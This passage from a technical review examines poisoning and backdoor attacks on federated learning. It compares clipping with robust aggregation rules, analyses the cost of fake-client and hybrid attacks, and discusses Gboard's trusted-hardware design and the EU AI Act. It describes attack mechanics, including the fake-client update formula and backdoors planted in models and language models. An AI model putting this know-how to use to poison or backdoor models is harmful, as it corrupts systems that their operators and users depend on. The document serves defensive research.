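on average. The number of clients per round cancels out. Larger rounds include more attackers, but each has proportionately less weight.

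In the FEMNIST simulation, with $p = 0.01\%$ and 500 rounds, the attackers' total contribution is $0.05C$, a twentieth of the largest update one client may send. If 20% of clients were hostile, it would be $100C$, or 2,000 times as much. Honest clients' updates also keep moving the model back towards low error. Clipping therefore looked sufficient largely because there were few attackers. The calculation is less reassuring about backdoors, which may need only a small change to the model.

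The experiments are consistent with this account. Within the practical limits, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 1 point on any of the three datasets when the server used norm clipping, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean. In most settings the reduction stayed below 1 point even when 1% of clients were hostile. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending manipulated updates. Accuracy was unaffected under MultiKrum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points under norm clipping.

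Clipping also requires much less computation. MultiKrum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 clients, whereas clipping only measures the length of each update. Some robust rules also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with unevenly divided data and no attack, clipping matched the 86.6% accuracy of plain averaging, but Krum reached only 46.9%. With 10% hostile clients on FEMNIST, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping, despite its stronger theoretical guarantee.

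An even simpler defence against data poisoning is to limit how much data each client can use. The strongest data attacks gave each hostile client 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled records, although an honest client held only about 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. More false records make the client's update larger and more harmful. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited the poison to 100 times an honest client's data, it had a negligible effect on every robust rule. The theorem about turning gradient attacks into poisoned data does not assume such a limit. Software on each device can enforce the limit, but only while the attacker does not control that software.

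### Backdoors under random selection

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (March 2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues extended the same programme to backdoors. They simulated 100 clients, between 1% and 10% of them hostile, and the server picked 10 clients at random in each round. Slower devices trained for fewer passes over their data, poor connections sometimes prevented a client from delivering its update, and each client held a different mix of classes. The six datasets covered images, text and tabular data.

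Earlier studies usually reported how well a backdoor worked in the final round. Chen and colleagues average its success over the last tenth of training and measure how much it fluctuates. If success swings between 20% and 90%, the final round could show either figure, while the average is about 55%. The researchers also record accuracy on the main task, because an operator is likely to notice a backdoor that ruins the model.

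Several attacks worked almost perfectly on many datasets under idealised conditions, but results under more realistic conditions depended heavily on the attack and the data. On hospital discharge records, three of the four attacks tested did poorly whatever the share of hostile clients. On shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients worked well at one share of hostile clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share. Adding hostile clients did not always make an attack stronger. On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, however, several backdoors remained highly successful.

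Only the rare-input backdoor of Wang and colleagues stayed effective on the hospital records, so random selection alone is a poor defence against it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of attacking under random selection with two calculations that make it look harder than it is. In the first, an attack must last five rounds in a row. Since the server picks 10% of clients each time, they put the chance at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%. That is correct for one given client in five given rounds. But if 10 of the 100 clients are hostile, the chance that a round includes at least one is

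$$1-\frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.67$$

and the chance for five successive rounds is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. This is some 13,000 times their figure. In a training run of 500 rounds, such a sequence is almost certain to occur somewhere.

The second calculation requires a 99% probability of at least four hostile clients in a round, which they say takes 71 hostile clients out of 100. The exact number is 69, because the server doesn't pick the same client twice in a round. The more important problem is that the calculation requires four hostile clients in a round, when many of the attacks described earlier work with one per round or one every few rounds.

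This version of the study reports results only for backdoors, although the software also includes attacks that degrade the model generally. It tests no defences and uses plain averaging because most of the platforms it surveys do, so it cannot show whether clipping would have stopped the backdoors that survived. It excludes scaled-up updates on the grounds that they damage the main task, which leaves out the step that gives model replacement its strength.

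The two studies also define "practical" differently. The smallest share of hostile clients in the 2026 experiment, 1%, is ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning and 100 times their limit for manipulated updates. The experiment could not test a smaller share because it had only 100 clients. The backdoors that survived might fail at 0.01%, but Wang and colleagues had found that attacking less often delayed their backdoor without preventing it.

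### Easy datasets and weak attacks

Unrealistic tests can make defences, as well as attacks, look more effective than they are. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that proposed defences. Of the papers that used MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, about 30% based most of their conclusions on it alone. Nearly half of the 50 papers gave every client a similar mix of data, and almost 40% tested only simple attacks, such as random noise or swapped labels, that were already known to work poorly.

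The choice of dataset can reverse a conclusion about a defence. When Khan and colleagues attacked the trimmed mean with 20% of clients hostile, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. A researcher who accepted a loss of up to 5 points and tested only on MNIST would call the defence sufficient, even though it fails that standard on the other two datasets.

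About 40% of the papers also used a training method in which clients send a gradient after every step. This method converges more slowly than federated averaging, so the attacker has more rounds to do harm. In an earlier test on MNIST with this method, the attack reduced the accuracy of a model trained with the trimmed mean from 96% to 81%. A slow method can therefore exaggerate the need for a new defence, and an easy dataset makes that defence look more effective than it is.

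Khan and colleagues re-tested FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model without fully retraining it, as a case study. The server stores past updates and uses them to estimate what honest clients would have sent, asking for real updates only occasionally. On MNIST, it restored accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the 92% achieved by training with honest clients alone. On harder data, it lowered accuracy even when nobody had attacked, from 82% to 79% on FEMNIST and from 66% to 61% on CIFAR-10.

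FedRecover also relies on a separate tool to identify the hostile clients. In a FEMNIST test with 60 hostile clients out of 300, recovery raised accuracy only from 57% to 59% when the tool was assumed to miss half of the hostile clients and wrongly exclude half of the honest ones. Accuracy with honest clients alone was 82%. When the tool made each kind of mistake 10% of the time, the recovered model still reached only 74%.

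To match the papers under review, these tests kept the 20% share of hostile clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues had called unrealistic. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), which extended the list of pitfalls to six, did the same. The criticisms of datasets and attacks hold at any share, but the accuracy figures do not apply to a large federation of phones.

Software bugs can also make attacks look more successful than they are. *BackFed*, a 2026 benchmark for backdoor attacks, reports such bugs in the published code of several attacks, so reproducing a result with the original code does not guarantee that the attack works.

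### Cheap fake clients

The estimate that few clients can be hostile assumes that an attacker has to take over real ones. Cao and Gong (2022) argue in *MPAF* that an attacker could instead create fake clients, since a single computer can imitate many phones. These clients have no genuine data and see only the shared models they receive. Shejwalkar and colleagues had ruled out this attack by assuming that production systems already block fake accounts. They argued that an operator troubled by millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning.

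The attack pulls the shared model $w^t$ towards a model $w'$ with random parameters, which is no better than guessing. In every round, each fake client sends

$$g^t=\lambda\,(w'-w^t)$$

where $\lambda$ is a large number. If the shared value of a parameter is 0.98, the random model's is 0.20 and $\lambda$ is 10, the fake update is −7.8. Because the target never changes, pushes from different rounds add up, whereas random noise would tend to cancel.

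Cao and Gong added fake clients to a federation of 1,000 genuine ones. Ten fake clients were enough to reduce the accuracy of a model trained with plain averaging to that of random guessing. With 100, accuracy under the trimmed mean fell by 32 percentage points on shopping records, even though the server was given the exact number of values to trim. Selecting only 1% of clients per round made little difference, because fake clients still made up the same share of those selected.

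Norm clipping helped only partly. On images of clothing, the model was 85% accurate with no clipping and no attack. Under attack, the best combination of clipping and the trimmed mean kept it 68% accurate. A lower clipping threshold weakened the fake updates further but also shrank honest ones too much.

This is partly because honest updates shrink as the model converges and eventually fall below the threshold, while fake ones stay at it, as Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) found in *Fake or Compromised?*. If the threshold is 0.5 and honest updates have shrunk to 0.04, nine honest clients contribute at most 0.36 in total, less than the 0.5 from a single fake client. Lowering the threshold during training should reduce this advantage.

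Mozaffari and colleagues also studied a hybrid attacker, which takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the synthetic images to many fake clients. They assume that access to a hijacked device costs $1 and that one device in 100 has the target app. An attacker who needs 100 real clients must buy access to 10,000 devices for $10,000, while 112 fake clients cost $112. The table gives the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when about 10% of clients are hostile.

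| Rule | 112 fake clients, $112 | 5 real and 106 fake clients, $500 | 100 real clients, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping, threshold 0.5 | 26.3 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Median | 27.0 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| MultiKrum | 1.3 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

At a tolerance of 5 points, MultiKrum is the only sufficient defence against purely fake clients. It works because their updates look nothing like those of honest clients, but an attacker with data from five real clients can defeat it. The hybrid attack does nearly as much damage as the expensive one and costs a twentieth as much, so ruling out attackers on grounds of cost requires knowing the cost of the cheapest effective attack.

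Clipping also depends on a good threshold. With a threshold of 2.0, the model was 83.7% accurate without an attack but only about 10% accurate, the level of guessing, when compromised real clients made up 10% of the federation. A threshold of 0.5 raised accuracy under attack to 41.7% but lowered it to 78.9% without one. Damage also varied with the task. On FEMNIST, fake clients making up 10% of the federation lowered accuracy under median aggregation by only 2.5 points.

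These attacks do not refute the result for large phone services, because they need a much larger share of clients. To make up 10% of a federation with 1,000 genuine clients, an attacker needs about 111 fake ones. With 35.5 million genuine devices, the attacker needs nearly 4 million fakes, all of which must pass the service's identity checks. Mozaffari and colleagues accept this distinction. They associate fake clients with insecure platforms and social networks, hybrid attacks with connected cameras and routers, and compromised clients with services such as Google's keyboard. Khan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, also accepted in 2023 that attackers can effectively poison small and medium-sized federations.

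### Realistic limits and the worst case

Cao and Gong also object to the reasoning behind realistic limits. They argue that security concerns the worst case, and that a single compromised client can ruin a model trained by plain averaging if the server selects it near the end. In the FEMNIST simulation with 0.01% of clients hostile, the chance that the server selects a hostile client in the last ten rounds is about 5%. Suppose training repairs any earlier damage, but an attack in those rounds reduces accuracy from 82% to that of random guessing, which is under 2% with 62 classes. The average loss over many training runs would be about 4 points, within a tolerance of 5, but one run in 20 would produce a useless model. An operator who trains only one model should consider that risk as well as the average.

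The example is a strong argument against plain averaging but a weak one against clipping, because a clipped late update can move the model only slightly. A more serious problem is that the server cannot count its hostile clients. The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% rest on estimates of what attackers can afford, and a flaw in a popular app could suddenly make those estimates too low. Percentages may also be the wrong measure for some attacks, such as the language-model backdoors that needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. A proof that covers up to 20% hostile clients would still apply if the number of attackers rose suddenly within that limit, provided its other assumptions held.

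However, preparing for such an attacker has drawbacks in every training run, even when nobody attacks. Some robust rules lower accuracy, exclude honest clients with unusual data, or require the server to see individual updates. For a large phone service with strong identity checks, the evidence favours clipping as protection against general degradation. This defence also depends on the identity checks, because an attacker who defeats them can raise its share of clients from 0.1% to 10%. At 10%, fake clients reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26 points despite clipping.

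The evidence does not cover rare-input backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues left backdoors out of their experiments but acknowledge in an appendix that simple label changes can plant one despite state-of-the-art defences. Wang and colleagues' backdoors got past clipping when 0.5% to 1% of clients were hostile, which is above the proposed limits but far below the 20% common in earlier research. None of these studies tests such backdoors against clipping when 0.1% of clients or fewer are hostile, so we don't yet know whether clipping would stop them in large federations.

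## What deployed systems and practitioners show

Chen and colleagues listed the privacy tools and poisoning defences of 14 software platforms for federated learning. All 14 offer at least one privacy tool, but only three have a listed poisoning defence. IBM FL offers Krum, while Flower and Alibaba's FedScope offer Krum and Bulyan. Six of the 14 are research simulators. Of the eight that support real deployments, only IBM FL and FedScope have a listed poisoning defence.

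These counts overstate the gap. Twelve platforms offer differential privacy (DP), which requires clipping, so many operators who turn it on for privacy also get some protection against poisoning. The table also omits some defences. It lists TensorFlow Federated and FedML as having none, but TensorFlow Federated includes an aggregator that discards extremely large updates and clips the rest, and FedML has a security module that includes Krum.

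None of the listed defences addresses inputs altered after training. The table shows only what each platform offers, and an operator may leave any of it switched off.

### Gboard before and after trusted hardware

Google has described one deployed system, its phone keyboard Gboard, in some detail. In the earlier version, the server received only securely aggregated updates and added noise using a training method called DP-FTRL. According to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), this method does not require the server to sample devices uniformly at random. That matters because phones are not always available.

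These tools address attackers who want information, but protection against a hostile phone was weaker. Daly and colleagues (2024) describe clipping as a local operation, which means the phone does it.

An attacker who controlled the phone's software could skip clipping, and a server that sees only the sum of the updates could not detect this without something like a range proof. Clipping looked sufficient in simulations of large federations, but in this system it depended on the phones running uncompromised software.

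The newer system, which moves training into trusted hardware, puts tighter limits on what a hostile phone can do. The table compares the two versions, and its last row uses an English model trained for 5,000 rounds.

| | Earlier system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| What a phone sends | A model update | Encrypted training data |
| Where clipping happens | On the phone | In trusted hardware on the server |
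| What an attacker can see before contributing | The current shared model | No model from that training run |
| Most rounds one phone can join | 8 | 3 |

An attacker who controls a phone can still upload false data, but must choose it before training starts and can no longer send an arbitrary update. This turns a model poisoner into the weaker of the two attackers that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical, the one who poisons data once without seeing the model.

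The newer system also removes an advantage for attackers who keep their phones plugged in. The earlier system was more likely to select devices that were available more often or at unpopular times. Fewer than a quarter of the available devices contributed to the Japanese model described earlier. If all of an attacker's phones had contributed, their share of contributing devices would have been about four times their share of available devices. The newer system collected 17.8 million uploads for the same kind of model in about six days and used all of them, without favouring particular phones.

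### What Gboard's privacy guarantee says about poisoning

Holding all the data before training starts also lets Google spread each phone's contributions further apart, which reduces the noise needed for a given level of privacy. For the English model, the required noise fell from 9.54 to 5.16 on the same scale.

Daly and colleagues then compared keyboards in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best new model matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The privacy parameter $\rho$ of zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) fell from 0.641 to 0.215, and a lower $\rho$ means a stronger guarantee.

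For normally distributed noise, $\rho$ converts to the measure $\mu$ used earlier for groups of poisoned records:

$$\mu = \sqrt{2\rho}$$

The new model's $\mu$ is 0.66 and the old one's is 1.13. For a harmful outcome that would occur in 1% of training runs without the hostile phones, the table gives the highest probability the guarantee allows once those phones contribute.

| Hostile phones | Old model, $\rho = 0.641$ | New model, $\rho = 0.215$ |
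|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% |
| 3 | 86% | 36% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 83% |

Cutting the privacy loss to a third extends the guarantee to only about 1.7 times as many phones. Google collected 11.8 million uploads for one English model, so if 0.01% came from hostile phones, that would be 1,180 phones. The formal guarantee gives no useful protection against that many. Any protection would have to come from the practical effect of clipping, which the live test did not show because it did not include an attack.

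### The attackers Google planned for

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) sets out the threat model behind the newer design. The main aim is to prove to each user that their data can be used only in approved, privacy-preserving analyses. Potential adversaries include data scientists who write intrusive queries, operators who run the same query repeatedly to average out the noise, and data centre staff who tamper with stored files. The first version does not cover physical attacks on the hardware, side channels such as timing, or flaws in the processor.

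In the Sybil attacks that Eichner and colleagues describe, an operator surrounds one real user with fake ones to learn that user's data. The more familiar Sybil attack comes from a client seeking influence over the model. If all the operator's fake users contribute zero, the total equals the real user's value. Participant-level DP, properly implemented, protects the real user even if everyone else is fake, but it does not stop fake users from spoiling the model.

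Programs in the newer design could compare individual contributions to detect poisoning, but only if the policy attached to each upload lists them. If Google discovered a new attack after collecting the data, it could not run a new detector on that data unless the policy already permitted it. An operator can load private processing code later, which could perhaps filter out implausible records. That code must handle each user's data separately, so it could not look for groups of phones that submit suspiciously similar data.

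Intel's OpenFL, as Daly and colleagues describe it, addresses poisoning more directly. It puts trusted hardware on the clients so the server can check which code produced an update before accepting it. This can stop a client from rewriting its update, but approved code will still train on false data.

Google is also adding cryptography to its trusted hardware. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a production system that relies on the hardware to compile usage statistics. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, point out that researchers regularly find new side-channel flaws in such hardware. Their system therefore adds up encrypted contributions without decrypting any individual one, even inside the protected area. The system is only for statistics, and if Google used the same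 method to train models, it would again need a way to limit contributions it could not read.

Inference-time attacks are a minor concern for a keyboard, because the person who types the input is usually the one who receives the suggestion. Spam filters and fraud detectors are much more exposed to these attacks, so experience with Gboard is of little help in protecting them.

### Access that practitioners report

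Most organisations do not run a system like Gboard. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI, about half of whom had models in production. The 43 questions included whether outsiders could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. Grosse and colleagues then compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

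| Attack | Common assumption in research | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training data, in 13 of 16 papers | 6.6% gave outsiders access to training data; under 10.7% took 10% to 30% of it from public sources |
| White-box evasion | The attacker has the model and can submit inputs | 4.1% allowed both |
| Black-box evasion | The attacker needs 100 to 1,000 queries, in 8 of 11 papers | 34.6% allowed the necessary access; 15.6% set no limit on queries, and 15.5% allowed fewer than 100 |

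Every attack in the study was possible against some of the systems, but Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume too powerful an attacker. The answers are self-reported and the sample leans towards Europe and North America, though neither problem seems likely to reverse that conclusion.

The conclusion does not apply to insiders in a federation. Three quarters of respondents kept their model from outsiders, but ordinary federated learning sends the model to every client, and each client fully controls its own training data. A company that joins a federation may therefore give its partners access that it would never give the public. White-box attackers were rare in the survey, but in a federation any ordinary participant could be one.

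The survey also found that 48.1% of respondents started from someone else's model and trained it further. This practice allows an attack that needs no hostile client. If a federation starts from a model that already contains a backdoor, comparing the clients' updates may not reveal the backdoor, because all the clients may be honest.

### What attackers do to deployed systems

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for attacks on deployed systems. A security company gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 on which its phishing detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used simple tricks known for decades, and there was no evidence that anyone had used gradients.

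A real system also surrounds its model with other defences. Facebook's spam detector has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that rely on many attempts, and an attacker may never learn which layer stopped a message. Laboratory tests that attack only the model can therefore overstate the danger to the whole system.

The number of queries, the usual measure of an attacker's effort, can also be misleading. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are worth having because such attackers are more common. This argument is sensible for a public website, but less so for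 a federation whose members all hold the model.

### Why an empty record proves little

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice. Grosse and colleagues do cite an earlier survey in which practitioners reported both poisoning and evasion. But these sources cover machine learning in general, so they do not show whether anyone has attacked a deployed federation.

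Finding no public reports of attacks, even after a thorough search, would be weak evidence of safety. If operators noticed one poisoning attack in ten and published one in ten of those, a hundred attacks would have a 37% chance of leaving no public record.

Attacks are hard to notice because a drop of two or three points in accuracy has many innocent explanations, such as a change in what people type or a badly chosen setting. A test like Gboard's, which tracks typing speed across millions of phones, could easily miss a harmful suggestion that appears only after one rare phrase. Inference-time attacks leave even less evidence if the operator does not keep the inputs.

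Privacy tools can also remove the evidence needed to investigate poisoning. With secure aggregation, the server never has the individual updates. In the newer Gboard system, nobody can read the uploads after the decryption keys expire, which takes 30 days in one example from Daly and colleagues. An operator who wants to investigate poisoning has to plan for it before training, for instance by keeping earlier versions of the model.

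Apruzzese and colleagues accept that their own search has this weakness and that attackers may be using gradients without anyone being able to prove it. They call for research on how to recognise adversarial examples after the fact.

### Training with strangers' computers

Some developers of language models now accept computing power from strangers over the internet. In 2025, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Contributors used the current model to generate answers to problems, and separate machines used those answers to update it.

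An open project breaks assumptions behind both kinds of federation. Members of a cross-silo federation know one another and can sign contracts. The operator of a cross-device federation writes the app, can check accounts, and gives each phone a tiny share of the result. An open project may have neither contracts nor control over the contributors' software, and it may have few contributors, each with powerful hardware. If 20 contributors have equal weight, each supplies 5% of every round, more than 300 times the share of one phone in a Gboard round. Selecting contributors at random also offers no protection if everyone takes part.

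One advantage of open projects is that their training problems need not be secret. INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC, a method in which a contributor submits a compact record of the model's internal calculations with each answer. A checker then repeats the calculations and compares the results with the record. A hospital federation cannot do this without showing the checker its patients' data.

Checking every contribution takes a lot of work, and occasional checks are much more likely to catch persistent attackers than those who act once. If a project checks 5% of contributions at random, it has a 92% chance of catching a contributor who cheats in 50 rounds, but only a 5% chance of catching one who cheats in a single round. The project therefore still needs to limit how much any one contribution can change the model.

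### The legal standard in Europe

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The law covers attacks during and after training, but it sets no maximum loss of accuracy and prescribes no particular defence. Grosse and colleagues consider the words "where appropriate" crucial because the access an attacker can get varies so much between systems.

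A keyboard is unlikely to count as high-risk, but software that diagnoses pneumonia probably does, because it is a medical device. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

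The wording fits federated learning imperfectly. Article 15 uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, such as a model that a developer downloads and trains further, whereas research on federated learning uses the term for manipulated updates. The Act also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a hostile hospital may be an authorised member of the federation. The general duty of robustness may still cover attacks by such a member, but a provider that worked only from the list of named attacks could overlook them.
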